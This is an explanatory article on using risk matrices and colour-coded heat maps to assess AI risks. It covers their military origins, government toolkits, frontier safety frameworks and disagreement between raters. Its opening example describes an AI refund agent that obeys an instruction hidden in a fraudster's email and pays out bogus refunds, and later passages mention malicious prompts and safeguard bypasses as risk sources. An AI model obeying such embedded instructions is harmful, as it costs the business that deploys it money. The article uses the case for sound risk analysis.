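# Risk matrices and colour-coded heat maps for communicating AI risk assessments

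## What is a risk matrix, and what is it used for in AI?

A risk matrix is a grid for rating risks. One axis shows the probability of a harm and the other shows its severity. Each cell has a risk level, usually marked with a colour from green to red. The format comes from weapons engineering and workplace safety. Governments, AI developers and researchers have since adopted it to rank the risks of AI systems, to show what safeguards achieve and sometimes to justify releasing a system.

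### The terms, through one example

Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can act on its own) answer customers' emails and issue refunds.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Here it is the combination of an agent that reads text from strangers and the power to pay out money, not the agent alone. Similarly, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) classes fuel as a hazard only when it is in the wrong place. Writers on AI often call a hazard a "risk source", as Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) do in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*.

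Gipiškis and colleagues use the EU AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The retailer's risk is that a fraudster hides an instruction in an email and the agent obeys it, paying refunds for goods nobody bought. Likelihood is how probable the harm is over a stated period, here the chance that such a fraud succeeds within a year. Severity is how bad the harm would be, here the money lost. Other documents call likelihood "probability" or "frequency", and severity "impact" or "consequence".

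With good numbers for both, nobody would need a grid. Jensen, Bird and Nichols (2022), in *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, give the underlying formula:

Risk = P(B) × (Loss | B)

This is the probability of a harmful event B, multiplied by the expected loss if B happens. A 60% chance of losing £50,000 comes to £30,000. But the retailer has never run such an agent before, and its staff have only rough opinions about the probability and the loss. With a matrix, they only need to pick a row and a column, and the cell where the two meet shows the risk level. The three-by-three example below uses invented figures.

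| Likelihood within a year | Minor loss (under £10,000) | Serious loss (£10,000 to £1 million) | Severe loss (over £1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (over 50%) | Medium (yellow) | High (red): **refund fraud** | High (red) |
| Possible (5% to 50%) | Low (green) | Medium (yellow) | High (red) |
| Unlikely (under 5%) | Low (green) | Low (green) | Medium (yellow) |

The ranges in brackets, called anchors, define words like "possible". The staff think the fraud is likely, and that it would cost tens of thousands of pounds before the accountants caught it at the end of the month. So they place it in the top row and middle column, where the cell is red. This red rating is the fraud's inherent risk, the level before anyone counts mitigations.

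A mitigation is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. The retailer might cap the refunds that the agent can pay without human approval at £1,000 a week. The cap doesn't stop fraudsters from writing emails, so the risk stays in the top row, but a month's losses now fall well under £10,000, so it moves one column to the left, into yellow. This remaining level is called the residual risk. The retailer judges whether it is acceptable using its risk criteria, which are rules it set in advance. It might have decided not to launch with any red risk and to require a director to sign off each yellow one.

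The rows and columns are ordinal scales, which show only order. If the retailer numbers its columns 1, 2 and 3, a loss in column 3 is worse than a loss in column 1, but not three times worse, since £5 million is a thousand times £5,000. The three yellow cells form a risk band, a group of cells with the same level and colour. A band can contain very different risks, here a near-certain small loss and a remote chance of ruin, which is one source of the mathematical objections to matrices.

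Organisations also have to decide where the colour bands begin and end, and those with the same grid decide differently. Jensen and colleagues describe a survey in which Kaya, Ward and Clarkson asked English hospitals for their matrices. Of the 100 that replied, 99 had a five-by-five grid with scores from 1 to 25, but they coloured it in 28 different ways, with three, four or five bands.

### Matrices and other heat maps

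A heat map is a table or grid whose cells are coloured according to a value. A coloured risk matrix is one kind of heat map, and business writers often use the two terms interchangeably. However, many coloured tables about AI are heat maps but not risk matrices. For example, a table might list sectors (health care, banking, energy) down the side and AI risks (fraud, outages, biased decisions) along the top, with each cell coloured by how vulnerable that sector is to that risk. This table has no likelihood or severity axis, and its rows could go in any order, unlike those of a risk matrix, which are ranked by likelihood or severity.

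In the table of sectors, the colour is the analyst's finding, such as red for fraud in banking. In a risk matrix, the designer colours the cells before anyone assesses a risk, and the finding is the cell assigned to each risk. A reader who doubts a red rating in a matrix can therefore question how the grid was coloured as well as where the risk was placed, instead of the single judgement behind a colour in the table.

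Risk matrices are not all oriented the same way, so it helps to read the axes before the colours. Jensen and colleagues put the highest-risk corner at the top right, as in the example above, but note that the US military's MIL-STD-882E puts it at the top left.

### Where the format came from

The risk matrix is newer than its simple design suggests. Its best-documented history runs through MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety. McAllister and Turner reviewed the standard version by version in a 2005 set of slides, *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, and found that the original of July 1969 had hazard levels but no matrix.

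In the revision of 28 June 1977, the Department of Defense set out four categories of severity, from "catastrophic" to "negligible", and six levels of probability, from "frequent" to "impossible". The Department suggested giving each a number and combining the numbers to rank hazards, but the section on risk assessment has no grid. The first matrices that McAllister and Turner found are in an appendix to the next version, MIL-STD-882B, of 30 March 1984. These matrices have five rows for frequency and four columns for severity.

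The Department of Defense later added numbers in *MIL-STD-882C*, of 19 January 1993. Its main text still described probability in words, but its appendix included a matrix with example ranges. "Remote" covered everything from one in a thousand down to one in a million, while the levels above it went up by factors of ten. McAllister and Turner explain that a committee chose the figures, that there were too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time, and that one in a million came from munitions work, where it had seemed unattainable. AI developers who use such ranges are therefore relying on figures that were a compromise.

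By then the format was spreading well beyond weapons. The general reference today is IEC 31010, a guide to risk assessment techniques published jointly by the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Organization for Standardization. According to the IEC (2019), the current second edition replaced the 2009 first edition and is meant to help people choose and apply techniques "in a wide range of situations". iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the guide, *Risk management*, lists "consequence/likelihood matrices" among its applications, alongside methods such as business impact analysis. The matrix thus went from a military appendix to a general guide within 25 years.

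### Three uses

People use a risk matrix for three jobs, and much of the disagreement about matrices comes from running them together.

One use of a risk matrix is to start a discussion. A team that has to put refund fraud in a single row soon finds out that the engineer thinks it is unlikely and the head of customer service thinks it happens every week. Læssøe, a risk consultant who prefers quantified analysis for real decisions, still uses the matrix as a "first-stop discussion tool" for emerging risks. Jensen and colleagues describe a more disciplined version, in which the team first rates a hazard as if nobody had taken any precautions, then rates it again for each proposed mitigation and records the change. The organisation can later use this record to show that it took care.

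The matrix can also communicate a result to people who did not take part in the assessment. For example, a director who sees that two of eleven risks are red knows where to look first. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends the matrix to this kind of reader for screening, which means deciding which issues need treatment first and which can wait.

The third use is deciding whether to go ahead at all. In 1993, for contracts under one of its optional provisions, the Department of Defense told contractors to use a figure from the appendix containing the standard's matrices both to rank hazards and to "determine the acceptable level of risk". In workplace safety, organisations often treat green as tolerable and red as intolerable. But Jensen and colleagues report that several authors advise decision-makers to treat the colours as indicators, not to base the decision on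 colour alone. A team that rates hazards usually lacks the information on costs and benefits that the decision requires, and its ratings are too rough to settle the matter by themselves.

Gipiškis and colleagues call deciding whether a risk is acceptable arguably the hardest step in making a general-purpose AI model safe, because it mixes moral with technical judgement. Under the EU's AI Act, they argue, the moral part should not be left to the developer's engineers or managers alone. In a mature field, an engineer can look up a threshold in a standard that the legislator has approved. Developers of general-purpose AI cannot do this, so they make a moral choice on other people's behalf, knowingly or not, when they colour a cell green.

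Each use of a risk matrix needs different evidence. A matrix helps discussion if teams that use it spot more hazards or settle their differences better than teams that do not. It communicates well if readers understand the grid as its makers intended. To support decisions, its ratings must be accurate and its acceptable region must be in the right place. Success at one use is little evidence of success at the others. A team can have an excellent discussion and still put the risk in the wrong cell, and readers can understand exactly what the makers meant by a rating that is wrong.

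Such evidence is thin for all three. In 2022 Jensen and colleagues could identify only four empirical studies of risk matrices in a large literature that otherwise consisted of reasoning and expert opinion. Two of the studies, including the hospital survey, looked at how English health services manage risk. A third asked students which words suit the rows and columns. In the fourth, Ball and Watt had students rate photographs of three public places with unprotected edges, where a fall could kill. The students had learned the basics of the grid but had no training in judging likelihood or severity, and their ratings were neither accurate nor consistent. That result is a good reason to distrust a deployment decision that rests on untrained people's ratings, but it does not test the claim that the grid makes people talk. None of the four studies tested whether organisations make good decisions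 when they use a matrix.

### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the broadest official survey of the field, covers risk matrices briefly. It was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report lists matrices among fourteen methods for analysing and evaluating the risks of general-purpose AI, and describes them as "a visual tool to help prioritise risks" by likelihood and potential impact. This description covers the use of matrices for screening, and does not claim that a matrix can show a system to be safe enough. The report then discusses benchmarks, model evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) in more detail.

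Bengio and colleagues add that some AI developers include "basic risk matrices" in their Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which explain how the companies will handle serious risks from their most advanced models. They cite one example, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* from the chipmaker NVIDIA (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025). It sets out two scoring schemes, neither of which is a plain grid of likelihood against severity.

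The first is a table that sorts a model into one of five levels, using the highest of its ratings for intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The second gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64 by multiplying its scores for likelihood, severity and observability, each with a maximum of 4. Severity covers only how long a harm lasts and how fast it sets in, not how many people it hurts or how badly. The observability score rises as the hazard gets harder to detect and predict.

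Simkin and colleagues fill in one sample entry, for a model that could spread disinformation. Its risk score drops from 49 to 5 once the developer blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and adds a hidden watermark to the output. No combination of the published scores multiplies to 49 (the nearest is 48), so the entry is best read as an example of how to fill in the form, not as evidence that those three measures remove nine-tenths of a real risk. The NVIDIA team puts little weight on the exact score of any single risk and more on comparisons between models and types of risk.

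Among the other frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare, Cohere's comes closest to a matrix because it rates the likelihood and severity of harm in context, from low to very high. Most of the others are based on what a model can do. When the Report came out in February 2026, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels and Anthropic's numbered safety levels depended on capabilities such as the ability to help with biological weapons. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company must apply a set of safeguards. The levels have no likelihood axis, so they would not form a risk matrix even if they were colour-coded.

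Developers have little basis for using a risk matrix to decide whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues found that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds like those used in aviation and nuclear power, and that no established mechanism exists for checking, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a rating exercise from December 2025, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria from established risk management, and the median score was only 18%.

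## How is a matrix for AI risks built?

A team builds a risk matrix in six steps. It chooses the AI system and time horizon to assess, lists the ways the system could cause harm, defines each level of likelihood and severity, chooses a rule for combining the two, divides the results into bands, and assigns an action to each band. The definitions and the rule require the most judgement, and a small change in either can reverse the order of two risks.

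The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* is a good example because most of its scales have numbers. The government published it on 8 September 2026 for public-sector teams that build, buy or run AI systems, along with a spreadsheet for recording and scoring their risks.

Suppose a council wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The council and all its figures are invented.

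### The system and the time horizon

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a general-purpose language model has too many uses for anyone to assess its risk in the abstract. Khlaaf's remedy is to define an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions a system is designed to operate in. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. Similarly, aviation regulators certify an aircraft design for particular conditions, and a company that wants to use one model in five fields needs five assessments.

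The council might write that its chatbot answers questions in English from residents of one borough, works from the council's published rules, and can look up a logged-in resident's existing claim but does not decide claims. These details determine much of the risk. For instance, the chatbot would have far less personal data to leak if it had no access to claims.

A likelihood scale should also come with a time horizon, such as the next year, as Koessler and Schuett (2023) of the Centre for the Governance of AI advise in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. They reviewed risk techniques from other industries for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

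If a serious data leak has a constant 10% chance of happening each year, the chance is about 41% over five years (1 − 0.9⁵) and under 1% over a month. On the UK scale, that is level 2 for one year, level 3 for five years and level 1 for a month. The UK likelihood table doesn't specify a period, so two teams with the same system and the same beliefs about it can arrive at different scores. The council picks a one-year period and writes it at the top of the sheet.

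### The list of harms

The UK toolkit sorts AI risks into nine categories, including fairness, security, technical robustness, and "contestability and redress" (whether people can challenge a decision and have it put right). Each category has a list of questions, and the government advises teams to write down as many scenarios as they can, however unlikely. Teams often do this in a workshop.

Khlaaf's method is more mechanical. Assessors go through five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where trouble could start, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets such as data. They have to consider each heading and how it interacts with the others, even where they see no risk. In Khlaaf's example entry, developers train a skin cancer classifier on data that under-represents some groups, and it misses more cancers when someone uses it on non-white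 skin. Under protected characteristics, the council would consider residents with a learning disability, whose questions the chatbot might misread.

The wording of a scenario affects its rating. "The chatbot gives a wrong answer" is useless as an entry. Even if only one conversation in a thousand goes wrong, the chance of at least one error in 10,000 conversations is 1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which is over 99.99%. The entry has to include the harm. The council settles on two:

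- Wrong eligibility answers lead residents to make bad claims, and staff spend tens of thousands of pounds' worth of time putting them right.
- The chatbot exposes the claims of several thousand residents, including their incomes and addresses.

The ratings also depend on how finely the team divides its scenarios. Koessler and Schuett point out that more detailed descriptions produce more risks, each with lower ratings. The council could make its matrix greener by splitting its 10% leak into five routes, such as a faulty login or a malicious prompt, at about 2% each. Every route would then fall into the lowest likelihood level, though residents' data would be no safer. Koessler and Schuett therefore recommend keeping the level of detail as consistent as possible.

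### Likelihood anchors

The UK scale has five levels, each with a word and a range of probabilities. The Queensland Government's *ICT Risk matrix*, an example scale for computing projects and systems, has the same five words with different ranges.

| Level | UK toolkit | Queensland Government |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rare | Under 5% | 0–5% |
| 2. Unlikely | 5–20% | 6–25% |
| 3. Possible | 20–50% | 26–50% |
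| 4. Likely | 50–80% | 51–75% |
| 5. Almost certain | Over 80% | Over 75% |

The government in London calls a 22% risk "possible", while the one in Brisbane calls it "unlikely". One calls a 78% risk "likely" and the other calls it "almost certain". If both governments had defined their ratings in words alone, without percentages, officials comparing them could have missed this disagreement.

Numerical anchors have weaknesses too. The bottom UK level covers everything from a 4% chance to one in a billion. That range is tolerable for late projects and budget overruns, which are rarely that unlikely. It is nearly useless for catastrophes, because people mostly want to know whether the chance is 4% or one in a million.

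Koessler and Schuett note that both scales typically have three to five points. Extra levels separate risks more finely, but only if assessors can tell the levels apart. Council staff can probably say whether a leak is more or less likely than 20%, but they would struggle to justify an estimate of 11% rather than 14%.

The UK government suggests four sources for the probabilities: historical data, tests of the model, expert judgement and trials with users. None fully meets the council's needs. If the chatbot gets 12 of 400 trial questions wrong, a rate of 3%, it would give 300 wrong answers over 10,000 conversations a year. At £100 of staff time each, the bill would be £30,000. But this assumes that the trial questions resemble real ones and that residents act on what they read. The benefits officers' informed guess is that such a bill has a 60% chance, which is level 4. The security team's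 is that a large leak has a 10% chance, which is level 2. Khlaaf calls determining the probability of failures in AI systems an open problem, and offers a matrix but no method for estimating the probabilities in it.

### Severity anchors

The UK toolkit has severity anchors for effects on the organisation, its staff, the people it serves and its reputation. Three of the numerical anchors show how the scale works.

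| Level | Financial loss | Operational downtime | Cost to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Under £10,000 | Under 1 hour | Under £1,000 |
| 2. Minor | £10,000–£50,000 | 1–4 hours | £1,000–£5,000 |
| 3. Moderate | £50,000–£200,000 | 4–8 hours | £5,000–£20,000 |
| 4. Major | £200,000–£1 million | 8–24 hours | £20,000–£100,000 |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over £1 million | Over 24 hours | Over £100,000 |

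The £30,000 bill for wrong answers is level 2. The council expects a leak to cost £500,000 in investigation, legal fees and compensation, which is level 4.

Putting several kinds of harm on one scale means deciding how much of one is as bad as a given amount of another. In the UK table, 25 hours of downtime gets the same rating as a loss of more than £1 million. That may be right for the system that pays the benefit, but it is hard to believe for a chatbot when residents can still phone the council.

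How the table weighs residents' money against the council's matters more. A £30,000 loss to the council is "minor", but £30,000 in costs to citizens is "major", if the figure means the total for all citizens. So if the wrong answers led residents to pay £30,000 of rent that the benefit would have covered, the severity would rise from 2 to 4. There is a good case for giving residents' money more weight, since people who need housing benefit have little. But the guidance doesn't explain the weighting, and a team that copies the table adopts a moral position it may never have discussed. Koessler and Schuett note more generally that there is no single correct answer to which harms are equally severe.

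A single event can also do several kinds of harm. The UK government offers a choice between combining weighted scores for each outcome and using the highest impact score. Suppose a leak costs £500,000 (level 4), keeps the chatbot offline for two days (level 5) and raises complaints by 3% (level 3). The highest score is 5, but weighting the three scores by a half, a quarter and a quarter gives 4. The council chooses the weights, and another council with the same chatbot could reasonably use the highest score instead and report a catastrophic risk.

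For harms with no natural unit, a team has to write the anchors in words. The UK anchors for reputation are nearly circular, since media coverage at the "minor" level is described as "minor". The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* to its guidance for Australian government bodies describes eight kinds of harm much more fully, at five levels each. The best descriptions include something observable. For example, one sign of severe reputational damage is that a minister expresses a loss of confidence in the agency, and two assessors could agree on whether that had happened.

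Other Australian anchors mix severity with the quality of the response or with likelihood. An "insignificant" privacy harm is defined partly as one that staff quickly rectify, so the rating depends on how good the response is as well as on how much data got out. The "severe" privacy level includes a "significant potential" to expose the data of a vast number of people. Potential belongs on the likelihood axis, so an assessor who follows the wording may count likelihood twice.

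### Multiplying the scores or looking up the level

In the UK toolkit, a risk's score is its likelihood level multiplied by its severity level.

| Harm within a year | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong eligibility answers | 4 (60%) | 2 (£30,000) | 8 |
| Personal data leak | 2 (10%) | 4 (£500,000) | 8 |

The two risks receive the same score, although the council's own estimates imply an expected loss of £18,000 from the wrong answers and £50,000 from the leak. Multiplying ordinal scores can cause worse errors than this.

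Multiplication is also symmetric, so a likely, minor harm always gets the same score as an unlikely, major one, whatever the organisation thinks about rare disasters. The UK government lets teams adjust for this by weighting risks according to their importance. A team with an internal system might give less weight to financial risks and more to transparency. If the council gave privacy risks a weight of 1.5, the leak would score 12 and top the list. Weights chosen after the scores are known can produce almost any order, so the council should set its weights before scoring the risks.

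In the Australian government's 2024 pilot, described in the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment*, an official rated likelihood and consequence (severity) and then read the risk level from a grid, without arithmetic. The chatbot's two risks are in bold, assuming the council's ratings also apply here.

| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
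| Almost certain | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely | Medium | **Medium: wrong answers** | Medium | High | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | **Medium: data leak** | High |
| Rare | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

Both come out as medium, so the chatbot example does not show how the two methods differ, but other cells do. If the rows and columns were numbered from 1 to 5 and multiplied, a likely, moderate harm and a possible, major one would both score 12, yet the first is rated medium and the second high. An almost certain, minor harm and an unlikely, severe one would both score 10, and again only the more severe harm is rated high. No set of cut-offs on a multiplied score could therefore reproduce this grid. The matrix is asymmetric because the more severe harm in each pair gets the higher rating.

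A lookup table lets its designers choose the rating for every cell, but they have to justify 25 separate decisions. The multiplication rule involves the same decisions, but they are harder to notice because the formula looks neutral.

### What replaced the Australian pilot

The pilot grid is no longer current. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tested the draft with 21 volunteer agencies between September and November 2024, then revised it and renamed it the AI impact assessment tool. An updated national policy of 1 December 2025 made such assessments mandatory for the AI uses it covers, and agencies have until 15 December 2026 to comply.

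Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), officials still find the risk level in a matrix, but they now start with inherent risk and leave the overall residual rating to the end. In the pilot, they took account of safeguards that were already in place or planned, and could skip the full assessment if every risk then came out low. A team that was too optimistic about its planned safeguards could therefore avoid the scrutiny that might have tested them.

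This closes most of the loophole. The agency defines inherent risk as the level before any new or additional controls, with "existing baseline or standard controls" in place, so a team can still lower its first rating by arguing that a safeguard is standard. The council might argue this about its login system, but it could hardly do so about a filter it hadn't built yet.

The list of risks also changed. The pilot had nine, including the risk that the AI would influence decisions affecting people. The new tool has eight and leaves this one out. Systems are often meant to influence decisions, and this becomes a harm only when the decisions are bad or unfair.

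### Bands and actions

To decide what to do about a score such as 8, teams following the UK guidance compare the risk with their organisation's risk appetite, which is how much risk it is willing to take. The five levels of appetite are averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager. Ideally, a department's board approves the chosen level. The guidance has no table that divides the scores into low, medium and high.

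The toolkit describes each level in words for each category of risk. On legal risk, an averse department accepts no project with any chance of a legal challenge, while an eager one accepts a high chance of losing in court if the benefits could be exceptional. The wording is inconsistent in places. For harm to people and the environment, an averse department rules out projects with a "high chance" of repercussions, but a minimal one accepts only a "low chance". Read literally, this makes "averse" looser than "minimal", although it is meant to be the strictest level.

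Since these descriptions contain no scores, the council has to write its own risk criteria. A cautious council might accept scores up to 6, require action on scores from 8 to 12, and refuse to launch with anything higher. Both chatbot risks would then need action. With the same ratings, a council with an open risk appetite might accept everything up to 10 and launch without changes.

The UK toolkit groups the possible actions into four kinds:

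- **Avoidance:** the council removes the chatbot's access to claims, which eliminates most of the leak risk but makes the chatbot less useful.
- **Limitation:** the chatbot passes questions about savings, the subject of most of its errors, to a member of staff.
- **Transference:** another party takes on some of the liability, for example a supplier that agrees to pay for leaks.
- **Acceptance:** the council records the risk and carries on.

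Transference is a questionable way to treat a risk. The UK government describes it as moving the risk to the third parties best placed to manage it, but one of its suggested treatments for poor accuracy is to tell users that they rely on the output at their own risk and must verify it themselves. A resident who asks a chatbot about housing benefit usually does so because they do not know the rules, so a warning would reduce the council's liability more than it would reduce the harm.

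In Australia, the risk level determines the next step. The highest rating for any single risk becomes the overall inherent rating, and officials who are unsure or disagree must choose the higher one, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Inherent risk assessment*. If every risk is low, the approving officer can end the assessment there, and the project can go ahead with plans for monitoring. A single medium rating leads to a full assessment, and a high one brings further requirements. At this stage officials use the matrix only to decide how closely to look at a system, and a rough tool is good enough for that. Wrongly rating a risk as medium creates some extra paperwork, but wrongly rating it low is more serious, so it makes sense to require the higher rating when in doubt.

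Organisations that multiply the two ratings usually set their bands by score, but a band that spans more scores can contain fewer cells. Lancaster University's *HSCR-GD005 Risk Scoring Matrix* (2024) has a "high" band from 12 to 16 and a "major" band, which requires immediate action, from 17 to 25. The "major" band contains only three of the 25 cells, because 20 and 25 are the only scores above 16 that can be produced by multiplying two numbers from 1 to 5. The "high" band contains five. Designers can check how strict their bands are by counting the cells in each one.

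AI developers are often vaguer than either government. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions, so it would be unclear which risks belong in a matrix's red cells.

### Matrices for more dangerous systems

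The UK scales suit a council better than a company worried that its model could help someone build a weapon. Khlaaf's matrix, which adapts the US military's MIL-STD-882E, covers more serious harms. It has five levels of frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and four of severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4. Severity is numbered in the opposite direction to the UK scales.

Khlaaf mainly changes the severity anchors, adding harms that a language model, unlike a faulty valve, can plausibly cause. Catastrophic harm still includes death, permanent total disability and irreversible environmental damage. The second category, "critical", now includes incitement, manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination that may lead to mental or physical harm.

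Each cell has a code instead of a score. Khlaaf gives the skin cancer classifier 2B, which means critical and probable. Assessors could dispute the 2, since a missed cancer can kill and death belongs in category 1, but they can at least see the severity rating they are disputing. With the chatbot's score of 8, a reader cannot tell whether the council is worried about frequent minor harm or rare severe harm. The team works out the code again after each set of mitigations until no undesirable risk remains. Khlaaf's table does not specify which of its 20 codes are undesirable, so each team has to set the risk bands itself.

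Khlaaf's top severity category starts at a single death, so it doesn't distinguish one death from a pandemic. Koessler and Schuett suggest that AGI companies add a fifth level, "global". They also suggest an asymmetric matrix that gives more weight to severity, because the likelihood of global harms is so uncertain. For example, a global harm at the middle level of likelihood might get top priority, while a "major" harm (the middle level of severity) at the highest likelihood would get only second priority. The illustrative matrix they reproduce from IEC 31010 instead gives more weight to likelihood. A company that copied it unchanged would rank frequent accidents above rare catastrophes.

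Better categories do not improve the estimates. Koessler and Schuett recommend the Delphi technique, a structured way to gather and combine expert forecasts, but warn that the results may be highly speculative. They offer two ways to reduce this problem.

A company can rate the sources of a catastrophe instead of the catastrophe itself. For example, it could replace the entry "terrorist attack with a novel pathogen" with a separate entry for users getting past each of the model's safeguards. Engineers can test whether a safeguard holds but can't run a trial of the attack. But someone still has to judge how much each failure would add to the chance of the attack.

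Alternatively, the company can replace likelihood with vulnerability, meaning how exposed the system is if a threat appears. The scale might be high, medium and low, based mainly on whether controls exist and work. The company then doesn't have to guess how many terrorists will attempt an attack. But inherent risk, the risk before controls are considered, becomes hard to rate because almost any system looks highly vulnerable without them. A vulnerability matrix also can't distinguish a threat that occurs every week from one that may never occur.

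Despite these difficulties, Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend risk matrices to AGI companies, partly because a matrix shows managers catastrophic risks alongside financial and legal ones. They do not think any of the techniques they review is sufficient for catastrophic risk, and say companies also need to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

### Adding a third factor

Some designers think that two axes leave out too much. NVIDIA's 1-to-64 hazard score, for instance, includes a factor for how hard a hazard is to detect or predict. The score is the product of three whole numbers from 1 to 4, so it can take only 16 of the 64 values in its range.

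A third factor can change the order of risks. Suppose the council adds a detectability score from 1 to 4, with higher scores for risks that are harder to detect. A leak would show up in the access logs within days, so it gets a 2. A resident who is wrongly told they are ineligible may close the page without the council ever knowing, so wrong answers get a 4. The leak now scores 16 and the wrong answers score 32, whereas the privacy weight of 1.5 had broken their tie in favour of the leak.

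The main attraction of the extra factor is that monitoring lowers the score. If the council has staff review a sample of conversations every day, detectability might fall from 4 to 1 and the score from 32 to 8. The lower score reflects a real reduction in risk only if, when staff spot a wrong answer, somebody contacts the resident in time to correct it.

Scoring detectability separately can also count the same thing twice. A harm that goes unnoticed usually lasts longer and does more damage, and a careful severity estimate already includes this. In NVIDIA's scheme, the severity score depends partly on how long a harm lasts, so a hazard that is hard to detect can raise the total through two of the three factors.

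## How do stakeholders set and revise the ratings?

The council's two scores of 8 are based on guesses by its benefits officers and security team. Other people could have guessed differently and reached a different decision with the same matrix. In a good procedure, people rate each risk alone, see where they disagree, and argue before they rate it again.

### How far raters disagree

People who use the same grid often place the same risk in very different cells. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, looked at hazards in public leisure and travel, and found that ratings stayed widely scattered even after lengthy reflection and learning. They put this down to differences in worldview and belief that assessors seldom acknowledge. If they are right, training in how to use the grid will reduce the scatter only partly, because two people can both understand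 the word "major" and still disagree about how far the public should look after itself.

Even experts can give unreliable risk ratings. *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* describes two exercises at a large European airline. When ten accident investigators rated 12 real events, their agreement was only low to moderate. In the other exercise, the researchers used software to weight the judgement of 14 experienced pilots, and concluded that they could rely on only four as experts. People assessing AI risks have much poorer accident records to draw on than aviation experts do.

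*A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security* reports that ratings in information security, a field closer to AI, vary even among experts, in some cases by several orders of magnitude. Less certain raters also tended to rate severity lower. In a colour-coded matrix, this tendency would shift poorly understood risks towards green.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports the worst agreement for AI itself. Three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and their agreement on both the likelihood and the severity of harm was about zero, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They disagreed most about the responses with the highest stakes. They also disagreed systematically, because they worked from different clinical frameworks, so averaging their ratings would produce a compromise between principles rather than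 a more accurate measurement.

Other raters have done much better. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for payments by AI agents. Their severity bands matched the original assessor's in 111 of 120 cases. After two practice examples, they answered 21 narrow questions about each threat instead of choosing a band, and the researchers calculated the band from the answers.

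In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 of the 30 controls and were within one level of each other on 29. Most disagreements were about controls that were documented but had no evidence to inspect, such as a vulnerability scan that might or might not run automatically.

People seem to agree when they answer narrow questions about things they can check, and disagree when they have to judge a harm as a whole. The council could therefore ask "Can the chatbot open a claim without a fresh login?", which will probably get more consistent answers than "How likely is a leak?" Consistent answers can still be wrong, because eight people who follow the same rubric will repeat any mistakes in it. The original bands in *Beyond the Mandate* came from a single person.

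Even a difference of one level on each axis can change a decision. If the leak were rated 3 and 5 instead of 2 and 4, it would score 15 instead of 8, and the council would refuse to launch.

### A rating workshop

The council could run a workshop like the one below. The private ratings and the order of discussion follow *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), and the second round of rating comes from the Delphi technique.

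The council invites five people: a benefits officer, a security engineer, a finance manager, an adviser from a local welfare charity, and a resident who claims housing benefit. Between them they know how the chatbot works, what its failures cost and how a wrong answer affects someone who is behind with the rent. A sixth person runs the meeting but gives no ratings. Beforehand, everyone gets the same page describing the chatbot, the two harms, the UK scales and the one-year period.

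Each stakeholder first rates every harm alone, in writing, with a brief reason. This guards against two common tendencies in groups: junior people defer to senior ones, and everyone stays close to the first number they hear. (Psychologists call the second tendency anchoring. It is unrelated to the anchors on a rating scale.) If the finance manager opens the meeting by rating a leak 1, the other four people's ratings are no longer independent.

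The facilitator then puts all the ratings on a screen.

| Rater | Wrong answers: likelihood | Wrong answers: severity | Data leak: likelihood | Data leak: severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits officer | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Security engineer | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Finance manager | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Charity adviser | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Resident | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The median ratings still give each harm a score of 8, so a facilitator who showed only the medians would have nothing to discuss. Averages would be no better, because the average severity rating for wrong answers is 2.8, or roughly "moderate", a rating nobody gave.

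The discussion starts with the likelihood of a leak, where the ratings differ most. The benefits officer chose 4 because an old test account can still open every claim in the system. The security engineer had never heard of the account. They disagree about a fact, so the engineer checks and finds the account.

The next item is the severity of the wrong answers. The three council employees were counting staff time, while the adviser and the resident were counting the rent that tenants would have to find themselves because they believed the chatbot and never claimed. Both groups had read the UK scale correctly, and their ratings differed because it rates citizens' losses more severely than the council's. The entry was at fault because it mentioned only staff time, so the team rewrites it to include residents' losses.

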